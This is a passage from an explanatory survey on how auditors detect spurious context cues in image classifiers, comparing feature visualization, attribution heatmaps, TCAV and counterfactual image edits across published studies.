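The units $f_1$ and $f_2$ both give their highest response, 1, to a dumbbell without an arm, and their lowest, 0, to an arm without a dumbbell. For either unit, an auditor would get a picture of a bare dumbbell and a picture of an arm, and would probably conclude that the unit detects dumbbells. But $f_1$ depends mainly on whether a dumbbell is present, and $f_2$ on whether an arm is absent, so for a photograph of a held dumbbell, $f_1$ gives 0.9 and $f_2$ gives 0.1.

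This result depends on how the inputs are limited. When each input has its own limit, the best image sets every input to one of its limits, so many different sets of weights produce the same image. In the earlier toy model, object and context shared a limited amount of contrast, so the best picture for $3o + c$ contained them in proportion to their weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of this kind could make a weighted sum predictable. But a deep network isn't a weighted sum of objects and contexts, so an auditor can't rely on such a penalty to make the network predictable.

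The theorems also describe the worst case. They prove that a function with the same pictures and different behaviour exists, but not that training is likely to produce it, so they don't conflict with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured. People may read the pictures correctly for many units of a real network, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably tell in advance which units those are. They argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how often that happens.

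Geirhos and colleagues looked for a way to tell which units are easier to interpret. Their theory suggests that units computing simpler functions should be, so they started from photographs that already activate a unit and measured how much the direction of optimization changes from one step to the next. They compared this measure with human interpretability scores for 84 units of InceptionV1, taken from a follow-up study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. Units whose direction changed less over the first steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and the human score. A second measure, how far the whole path strays from a straight line, showed no relationship with the scores. They call the evidence preliminary, and the correlation is too weak for an auditor to use in deciding whether to trust a particular picture.

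The theorems also apply to photographs. Two units can respond most strongly to the same five or ten photographs and still respond very differently to others. Photographs had a practical advantage in the human studies, but an auditor who relies on them still has to test the conclusion on new images.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualizations no longer match its behaviour on photographs. They still recommend feature visualization for exploring a network and suggesting hypotheses, always alongside photographs and other methods, but not for confirming those hypotheses.

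## Do attribution methods find hidden context more reliably?

Attribution methods complement feature visualization because they start from a real photograph and mark the parts that influenced the model's output. No image prior or generator can add an arm to the picture, so if a heatmap marks an arm, the photograph contains one. However, the mark may not reflect how much the model relies on the arm.

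### From a photograph to a heatmap

The simplest heatmap shows how large the gradient is at each pixel of a photograph. Activation maximization uses the same gradient to change an image. These heatmaps tend to be speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over many slightly noisy copies of the photograph. Another variant, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

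Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the channels of a late layer, which respond to larger things such as parts of objects. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $f$ is the class logit, the heatmap is

$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

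where $Z$ is the number of positions. Each channel gets a weight $\alpha_k$, which is its average gradient, and the heatmap is brightest where channels with high weights are active. The map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells for the networks they used.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs only the model's outputs. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches and runs the model on each altered version. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with one weight per patch, and counts versions closer to the original more heavily. The patches with the highest weights are the explanation.

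The earlier toy networks show how these methods can disagree. Suppose a photograph of a held dumbbell has $o = c = 0.7$, and the dumbbell and the arm each have their own patch and their own channel. The table gives the importance of the dumbbell, then of the arm. The Grad-CAM values leave out a constant factor, and the LIME values weight all four greyed-out versions of the photograph equally.

| Response $f$ | Gradient (size only) | Grad-CAM | LIME |
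|---|---|---|---|
| $3o$ | 3, 0 | 2.1, 0 | 2.1, 0 |
| $3o + c$ | 3, 1 | 2.1, 0.7 | 2.1, 0.7 |
| $\max(3o, 2c)$ | 3, 0 | 2.1, 0 | 1.4, 0.7 |
| $3o - 2c$ | 3, 2 | 2.1, 0 | 2.1, −1.4 |

For $\max(3o, 2c)$, the gradient and Grad-CAM leave the arm blank, although the arm alone would still score 1.4. Covering only the arm doesn't reveal its effect either, because the score stays at 2.1. LIME gives the arm some weight because it includes versions with the dumbbell hidden, but that weight shrinks towards zero if the version with both parts hidden hardly counts. So a cue that can replace the object is hard to find in photographs that contain both, as it was with feature visualization. For $3o - 2c$, the gradient heatmap marks the arm without showing that it counts against the class, and Grad-CAM removes the arm.

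Selvaraju and colleagues point out that synthesized images describe a model overall and not its prediction for a particular photograph. A heatmap describes only one prediction, so an auditor has to look at many of them to learn about a class. It also shows where the model found evidence, but not what the evidence was. A bright spot on a hand gripping a dumbbell could be due to the skin, the shape of the grip or the bar between the fingers. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14-by-14 map is 16 pixels wide and may well include all three.

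Attribution methods usually also need the photograph to contain the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* trained a network to tell sheep from cows on photographs where a patch marked the sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM couldn't reveal the reason from photographs of the misclassified sheep, because the patch wasn't in them.

A cue with a fixed position can be an exception. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to use a small marker in the top left corner. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the marker in every marked test image, and in the same empty corner in 92% of the unmarked ones. For a gradient heatmap, the figures were 96% and 56%. A bright empty corner is a useful warning, but an auditor would still have to find out what cue the network had learned to use there.

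### The snow and the source tag

Two cases did much to give attribution methods their reputation for exposing spurious cues. In the first, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was on snow and no husky was. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

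In a test of the attribution method LIME, 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Two predictions were wrong, for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a feature it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

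The explanations probably helped, but no group was asked again without seeing them, so some of the change may have come from being asked twice. It was also an easy case, because the classifier relied almost entirely on the background. A network that also recognized wolves would produce a heatmap marking both the animal and the snow, which is harder to interpret.

The second cue was in the training data by accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs. It used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the whole output score among the pixels. For one horse photograph, LRP assigned most of the score from a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier, to a source tag in the lower left corner. When applied to a neural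 network trained on the same data, it assigned most of the score to the horse and rider. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

The researchers edited photographs to confirm that the Fisher vector model was using the tag as a cue. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened that model's "horse" score and left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap, which the researchers used to choose what to edit.

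The researchers first saw the tag in individual heatmaps. They then built SpRAy, a method that searches whole datasets by shrinking the heatmaps to a common size and grouping similar ones. For "horse", it found four groups: one for the horse and rider, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, and two for the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide photographs.

SpRAy also found a cue that manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed. The neural network recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make each image square. This padding was usually plain blue because the sky was. Changing it strongly affected the output. This is a good argument for clustering heatmaps, since a person who looks at them one at a time can easily dismiss a bright edge as noise.

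### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution methods work when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on three tasks: estimating an age group from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and telling ten dog breeds apart. They made each faulty network by adding one cue to the training images of a single class. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

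To confirm that a network relied on its cue, they defined a spurious score. Let $x^{+c}$ be image $x$ with cue $c$ added, and $j$ the class that had the cue in training. The score is

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big(f(x^{+c}) = j \ \big|\ f(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $f(x)$ here is the class the network predicts. It is the share of images that switch to class $j$ when someone adds the cue. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. They therefore compared nearly total reliance with almost none. A network like $3o + c$, in which an arm raises the dumbbell score without deciding the answer, might belong to neither group.

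They compared heatmaps using a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
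|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue (K-SSD) | Spurious network on tagged images, with an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | Spurious and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (FAM) | Spurious and normal networks, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, ideal map (FAM-GT) | Normal network on tagged images, with an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

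K-SSD simulates an auditor who already suspects the tag and examines images that contain it. The heatmaps did fairly well on this measure. CCM simulates an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. A high score means the spurious network's heatmaps look normal, so nothing would warn the auditor. FAM and FAM-GT simulate an auditor who examines tagged images from a network that ignores the tag. High scores mean the heatmaps wrongly suggest that the network relies on it.

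The false alarms are the most damaging result. On dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps of normal networks scored 0.76 for similarity to the ideal map of the tag, while those of networks that relied on the tag scored 0.71. For the other three methods, the networks that relied on the tag scored higher, but by no more than 0.07. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned very little about whether the network used it.

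The CCM scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown cue, but three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays. That is weak similarity by their own rule, so the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks did differ. The measure doesn't include how much the heatmaps of two normal networks differ, which Denain and Steinhardt used as their baseline. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the difference was a warning sign or ordinary variation.

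The heatmaps failed to reveal the blur even when the auditor knew about it. K-SSD fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 on hand X-rays and was no higher than 0.35 on any task.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, the method that found "arms" important for "dumbbell". To find a direction for a concept, TCAV collects the network's activations for example images of the concept and for random images, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The direction $v_C$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. If $a(x)$ stands for the activations for image $x$, $h_k$ for the rest of the network up to the logit of class $k$, and $X_k$ for the images of that class, then

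$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

The score doesn't depend on how much the logit rises. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless directions by repeating the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and discarding concepts whose scores aren't reliably different from 0.5.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it detected the blur less reliably. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, the scores didn't distinguish spurious networks from normal ones, so TCAV won't alert an auditor who doesn't think to test for hospital tags.

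The study also tested a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. That method also worked only if the auditor started from an image containing the cue.

### What people concluded from the explanations

The similarity scores don't measure what a person would decide, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some participants that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

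| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

TCAV was the only method that led people to reject the spurious model conclusively, and only when they had been warned about possible cues. The explanations had some use even without a warning, since people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop anyone from using the model. One-point differences also need some caution, because people who were warned but saw no explanation rated the spurious model higher than the normal one.

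Kim and colleagues had found similar problems in an earlier test. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom, which named the right class more often in some training sets than in others. They estimated what each network relied on by testing it without captions. Fifty people looked at heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and they were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. TCAV scores closely matched the estimates from the test without captions.

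### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) disagreed with Adebayo and colleagues about what explanations contain. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The classifier learned from the explanations of 140 of these networks, then predicted from a single explanation whether one of the other 60 relied on the cue. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, where 0.5 is chance.

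The experiments used two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. The heatmap method was Integrated Gradients.

| Explanation | Flat shapes: square / stripe / noise | 3D shapes: square / stripe / noise |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.80 / 0.83 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 / 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.87 / 0.70 |
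| Extracted concepts | 0.72 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.72 / 0.57 |

On the 3D shapes, heatmaps revealed the spurious networks almost every time, even for images that had no cue and belonged to an unaffected class. But a person would see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they use different readers. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps look different and whether people act on them. Cardozo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps contain any usable information, and gave the reader thousands of labelled examples. Both conclusions can be right, and the low CCM scores even fit the second, since they show that heatmaps differed on untagged images.

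Cardozo and colleagues' classifier had been trained on explanations from networks with the same cue, although they call the cues unknown. An auditor who has one network and doesn't know what is wrong with it has no such explanations to train on. The result suggests that software could screen heatmaps for cues it has been trained on, but not yet for new ones.

They also found a weakness in the similarity measure. On the flat shapes, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 for K-SSD, while a perfect heatmap scored 1.000. The problem may be smaller on X-rays and photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues report that two unrelated images score close to zero. Still, accuracy with a known chance level is much easier to interpret than this similarity score.

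### Do heatmaps follow the model or the image?

The source tag stands out from the photograph, so a heatmap might mark it even if the model ignored it. *Feature salience* tested this with its watermarked images of cats and dogs. The networks trained with the watermark mostly on dogs had learned to use it, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer matched the class. For the control networks, which had seen the watermark equally often on both animals, the AUC stayed at about 0.89.

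All five attribution methods nevertheless assigned the watermark roughly twice the average importance in both kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61 to 70% of the variation in the importance of the watermark area, while whether the network had learned to use the watermark explained only 2 to 3%. The watermark's importance was even higher in networks trained on images without watermarks.

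The researchers then reversed how they stored brightness, so that dark pixels had large values. The images looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but for three of the five methods the watermark now lowered the area's importance, at least in networks trained on watermarked images. One of those three methods was a version of LRP that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on the horses. The edited photographs still show that the Fisher vector model used the tag, but a heatmap for a model that ignored the tag might have looked much the same.

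They found a similar problem with brightness, a diffuse cue. They darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs, and the networks learned to use brightness. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in brighter images, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, Deconvolution, responded only slightly to the difference in training.

The study tested one standard type of network with each method's default settings, so other combinations might do better. The methods consistently gave slightly more importance to the watermark when the network used it. An auditor could therefore detect the difference by comparing many heatmaps with those of a control model, but not by looking at a few from the audited model.

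Some newer methods train a second network to draw the heatmaps, and this network can add its own biases, much as an image generator does. *Learn to Rank* (2026) tested one such method on a vision transformer that had learned to recognize sunglasses by a small white circle. The drawing network had been trained on the unaltered classifier, and its first heatmap highlighted the usual features of the class. The heatmap shifted towards the circle only after the drawing network was adjusted on the altered classifier for up to five rounds.

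### Comparing heatmaps across models

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare the audited model with one trained for the same task on balanced data and one that predicts the suspected attribute. In CelebA, for example, they would compare a hair-colour model with a balanced hair-colour model and a gender model. They divide each image into regions, rank the regions by importance to each model and take each region's median rank over the test set. If the audited model's ranking is closer to the gender model's than to the balanced model's, it may be using gender.

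This approach can find evidence, such as signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan, in regions where people see nothing unusual. Achara and colleagues report that their scores track the strength of the association in training and distinguish local cues from diffuse ones. But the auditor must already suspect the attribute and have labels for it. The evidence is also only a correlation, because two models can use the same region for different reasons.

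Combining heatmaps over a dataset can miss cues whose position varies between images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that this method assumes the cue contributes in the same place each time. That assumption suits X-rays and centred faces better than photographs of dumbbells, where an arm can enter from any side.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) measures the importance of recognizable concepts instead of positions. The researchers made a planted shortcut steadily more common in training, so that the network relied less on the real concepts. A method that measures reliance correctly should then assign those concepts less importance. With such a method, a drop in the object's importance could warn an auditor about a cue that nobody has named. But the auditor would need comparable models to know what level of importance is normal, and would still have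 to find the cue.

### Which cues each family can find

| Cue | Feature visualization | Heatmaps | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and separate from the object, in photographs the auditor has | Sometimes, depending on the recipe | Often marked, but also when the model ignores it | Yes, if the auditor tests it |
| Visible, but in none of the auditor's photographs | Sometimes | Rarely, and then only its position | Only if the auditor thinks of it and finds examples |
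| Diffuse, such as blur, brightness or style | Poor results so far | Poor results so far | Struggled with blur |
| Overlapping the object | Could appear, but is easy to mistake for part of the object | Can't be separated from the object | Yes, if the auditor tests it |

The first row matters most for the arm and the dumbbell. Adebayo and colleagues' unknown tag was hard to find partly because their measure assumed the auditor had only untagged images. If most photographs of dumbbells contain an arm, the auditor will have plenty of images with the cue. The greater risk is that a heatmap highlights the arm even when the network doesn't rely on it, because an arm is large and has clear edges. To support the claim that the network relies on arms, a heatmap must show the arm more prominently than heatmaps from a network that doesn't.

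Feature visualization has a clearer advantage when the cue is missing from the auditor's photographs, since it can generate images of things that aren't in them. Entrants in the 2024 competition used it to name planted objects, though they knew which classes to examine.

Diffuse cues remain difficult for all three families. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that LIME can't explain a model that calls sepia photographs "retro", because the tint isn't confined to any patch. TCAV doesn't depend on location, so in principle it can test a tint or a blur. Kim and colleagues used it to find that red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra". Not depending on location also makes TCAV the best of the three for cues that overlap the object, provided the auditor can collect examples of the cue without the object.

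These studies don't give an overall ranking, because Adebayo and colleagues didn't test activation maximization. Casper and colleagues tested feature visualization and attribution methods on the same patches, but they asked people to name the cue from synthetic pictures and scored 16 attribution methods on locating it. Denain and Steinhardt compared the two approaches more directly and found that the better one depended on the fault. Synthetic pictures were better at detecting backdoors, while Integrated Gradients was better at detecting printed class numbers.

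## What can counterfactual images settle that a visualization cannot?

An optimized picture or a heatmap can suggest that an arm matters to the "dumbbell" class. To measure how much, an auditor can remove the arm from a photograph, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. The difference between the two outputs is the model's reliance on the arm in that photograph, because only the arm changed. Real edits only approximate this, but even a rough edit can give an estimate of the effect's size and show whether the arm alone is enough to produce the label.

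### Four versions of one photograph

Suppose an auditor makes four versions of a gym photograph, showing both the dumbbell and the arm, only the dumbbell, only the arm, or neither, and records the model's probability for "dumbbell" on each. The numbers here are invented.

| | With arm | Without arm | Effect of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dumbbell | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Without dumbbell | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
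| Effect of the dumbbell | 0.72 | 0.60 | |

In this scene the model relies on both the dumbbell and the arm, but two to three times as much on the dumbbell. It doesn't need the arm, since "dumbbell" still gets 0.61 without it, more than any other class. The arm alone, at 0.22, would make the model wrongly predict "dumbbell" if the remaining 0.78 were spread thinly over hundreds of classes, but not if "barbell" got 0.5.

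Whether the arm matters more when a dumbbell is present depends on the scale. Adding the arm raises the probability of "dumbbell" by 0.33 when the dumbbell is there and by 0.21 when it isn't, but it multiplies the odds by about 10 in the first case and about 28 in the second. An auditor should report all four numbers and not make much of the difference between 0.33 and 0.21.

The toy networks $3o$, $\max(3o, 2c)$ and $3o - 2c$ share the same best picture. To tell them apart, an auditor needs all four versions of an image: object with context, object only, context only and neither. If the object $o$ and context $c$ are each either fully present or absent, the scores for these versions are 3, 3, 0, 0 in the first network, 3, 3, 2, 0 in the second and 1, 3, −2, 0 in the third. Removing only the context would distinguish the third network from the other two but wouldn't separate the first from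 the second.

### Old objects on new backgrounds

The crudest way to make counterfactual images is to cut objects out of photographs and paste them onto other backgrounds. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this for nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and called the result ImageNet-9. They made each new background by taking another photograph and covering its object with repeated copies of a strip from the surroundings. One test set used backgrounds from photographs of the same class, and another used backgrounds from photographs of a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first set to the second measures how much a model relies on the background.

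| ResNet-50 trained on | Original photographs | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Drop between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The table shows why the same-class set is needed as a control. The ImageNet network lost 14 points when its objects were moved to another background of the right class, probably because of rough edges and other traces of the cutting. Comparing the original photographs directly with the random backgrounds would have put the network's reliance on background at 20 points instead of 6. Across all the networks tested, the drop from same-class to random backgrounds was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the number of classes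 or the amount of training data explained this difference, and neither explained much of it.

Averages also hide the worst cases. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers could find a background that made a network predict the background's class. One insect background made a network classify 52% of the other objects as "insect". These figures come from a search for the most misleading background, so they don't measure how often a network would fail on ordinary photographs.

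More recent models still behave this way. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes into 1,137 scenes whose original object they had painted out. They ranked the pairings by how far apart ten classifiers represent the pasted object's class and the original object's class. Accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew in all 35 models tested, including CLIP. The drop from the closest pairings to the most distant was 9 to 19 points. The trend held after controlling for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample of 30,000 images, for visible seams.

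Accuracy fell on most backgrounds as the pairing of object and background became stranger, but it rose on a smaller group, more often human surroundings than natural scenes. A gym is a human setting, so the average decline is weak evidence of how a gym background affects accuracy on dumbbells.

Swapping backgrounds has the advantage that nobody has to guess the cue first, but the result doesn't identify the cue. A drop of 6 points shows that something behind the object matters, and the auditor still has to find out whether it is the water, the reeds or the horizon.

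### Taking objects out and putting them in

Removing one object at a time gives a more specific answer. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) does this with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. Its method, SPIRE, takes photographs that contain both a main object and a second one, covers the second with a grey box, and counts how often the model changes its answer about the first. Covering the people in photographs of tennis rackets changed a ResNet-18's answer about the racket 63% of the time.

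Because the outlines already exist, SPIRE can try every pair of objects. Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs and found 29 in which removing the second object changed the model's answer at least 40% of the time. Some of these could be expected from the photographs, since 99% of the rackets appear with a person. But "toothbrush" and "person" are also among the 29, even though people are no more common in photographs with a toothbrush than in the rest of the collection. Some cues count against the object. A cat, for example, makes the model less likely to predict "tie". SPIRE can find these negative cues because it counts changes in either direction, whereas a picture that maximizes "tie" would leave out the cat.

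With the toothbrush, the model may have learned something that simple counts don't reveal, or the result may be an effect of the grey box, since a box over somebody's face and hand changes most of what surrounds a toothbrush. For the racket, unedited photographs provide separate evidence: the model recognized 86.6% of rackets with people around and 41.2% of those without. Rackets without people could be harder to see for other reasons, and grey boxes could confuse the model, but it would be odd for both problems to produce the same false result.

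One photograph from this study also shows how an edit can correct a conclusion drawn from a heatmap. The heatmap suggested that the model wasn't using the person to detect the racket. But the model no longer detected the racket when the researchers removed the person, and it still detected one when they removed the racket and left the person.

SPIRE's count includes only changed answers, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would score the invented dumbbell photograph as "no change", although the probability fell from 0.94 to 0.61. The count also uses only photographs that contain the main object, so it can't show whether the second object alone would be enough to produce the same answer.

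Inserting an object reverses the experiment, as when earlier studies pasted fences and source tags into photographs. Plumb and colleagues used insertion mainly for repair. They trained a model to tell runways from streets and found that removing the aeroplanes changed its answer for 50.7% of the runway photographs. They then retrained it with aeroplanes removed from every photograph that had them and added to every one that didn't. Average precision, which measures how well the model ranks the right photographs above the wrong ones, rose from 48.9 to 83.2 on a test that weighted scenes with and without aeroplanes equally. An improvement that large is strong evidence that the original model relied on aeroplanes.

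### Letting the classifier choose the edit

So far the auditor has decided what to change. In a visual counterfactual explanation, a program instead starts from a photograph and uses the classifier's gradients to look for a small, realistic change that would alter the classifier's output. A person then looks at what changed.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, do this by adjusting the inputs of a diffusion model. Leaving out a matching term for the generator's compressed version of the image, they look for

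$$\max_x\ \left[\log p_f(y \mid x) - w\,\lVert (1-S)\odot(x-\hat{x})\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the photograph, $x$ the edited image, $p_f(y \mid x)$ the classifier's probability for the target class $y$, and $w$ the weight of the penalty. The mask $S$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so changes to the background are costly and changes to the object are free. In a user study, people preferred these edits to those of an earlier diffusion method 59.5% of the time and the earlier ones 18.1% of the time. They also called 76.0% of them realistic, against 40.4%.

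However, realism isn't the main thing an auditor needs, and this version of the method is poorly suited to finding context. If the background can hardly change, the edit will turn a dog into a cat on the same lawn whether or not the classifier relies on the lawn. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) goes further by penalizing changes to spurious factors. That makes sense for someone who wants to know which parts of the object matter, but it suppresses the changes that would expose a spurious cue.

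Augustin and colleagues therefore also invert the mask, so that the object has to stay the same and the background may change, while the optimizer raises or lowers the activation of one unit. They call the results neuron counterfactuals, and tried the method on units that people had labelled spurious in Salient ImageNet. For "fiddler crab", raising the unit's activation spread more sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. The same happened with dry grass for "prairie chicken". In both cases the classifier's confidence in the animal changed greatly, although the animal itself barely changed.

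This method combines feature visualization and a counterfactual test in one step, and has an advantage over the older "feature attacks" on the same units. The feature attacks reached higher activations but mostly lowered the classifier's confidence in the class. Their exaggerated images showed what activated the unit, but not how the unit affects the classifier's prediction on a photograph.

Augustin and colleagues think their results strongly suggest that sand and dry grass can trigger the label with no animal there. These edits can't show that, because the crab was in the picture throughout. In an experiment that comes closer, they started from photographs of a fireboat and an alligator and increased the component that Neuhaus and colleagues had linked to "great white shark". The surface of the water changed and nothing like a shark appeared, but the classifier labeled the images "great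 white shark" with the boat or the alligator still in view.

Newer methods give the user more control over the edit. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) lets the user switch named concepts on and off, and a mask confines the changes to the most relevant regions. The method builds the classifier into the generator because earlier methods needed a separate classifier that worked reliably on noisy, half-finished images. This is a drawback for an audit because the edits follow the built-in classifier, so an auditor would have to run the finished images through the model under test.

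### Asking a second classifier what changed

Somebody still has to look at each edited image and name the difference. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) uses other classifiers to do this. If an edit that lowers one classifier's "smiling" score also lowers another's "arched eyebrows" score, the two classifiers probably use some of the same features.

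They compress a photograph to a code with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. They then move the code in the direction that lowers the output of the classifier under test, $f_b$, until that output has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise again. Rebuilding the image from the new code gives the counterfactual. For a second classifier $f_1$, the relative change is

$$\frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_b}$$

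where $\Delta$ is the change in a classifier's output from the rebuilt original to the counterfactual. A value of 1 means that both outputs moved together, 0 that the second didn't react, and −1 that it moved equally far the other way. Both images have passed through the autoencoder, so its ordinary blurring affects them equally.

To check the method, Cohen and colleagues built a faulty "smiling" classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier. On an example photograph, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 with the original classifier to 0.97 with the faulty one. The measure can also differ from correlations in the training data. Labels for "male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated, but an edit aimed at one had little effect on the other, so the classifiers apparently hadn't learned shared features from that correlation.

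On Waterbirds, the average relative change between the bird classifier and a water classifier was 0.35 after ordinary training, so an edit that lowers the "waterbird" output by 0.6 would lower "water" by about 0.2. After training with GroupDRO, a method by Sagawa and colleagues that protects the worst group, the relative change fell to 0.25 and the AUC on birds with mismatched backgrounds rose from 0.69 to 0.92. The relative change fell as expected, but the fall was fairly small beside the very large gain in performance, so it is hard to interpret as a measure of how much the bird classifier relies on water.

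The result for hair colour is more worrying. The relative change between "blond hair" and "male" was only −0.05 for an ordinarily trained model, although gender is a well-known cue in this task. Perhaps this model used gender very little. Or perhaps darkening the hair was the most efficient way to change its answer, so the edit left the face alone. Classifier-guided editing searches for one efficient way to change the answer, so it won't reveal a cue that this change doesn't involve.

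Cohen and colleagues describe two ways the second classifier can mislead. A cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both react to beaches will appear aligned, although the two animals have nothing to do with each other. And a "beach" classifier that detects the absence of cows won't react when an edit removes a beach, so a real dependence on beaches would go unnoticed. They suggest using several classifiers for each concept, trained on different data. The autoencoder is also a limit, since the one they used for birds had been trained on a broad range of photographs and had trouble changing the birds' features.

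### What else changed in the picture?

A counterfactual pair isolates the effect of one feature only if nothing else differs between the two images, and edited images rarely meet that condition completely. For example, an arm is hard to remove from a photo of a dumbbell because the fingers wrap around the bar and the arm casts a shadow. The edit can also leave the dumbbell hanging in mid-air, which is itself strange.

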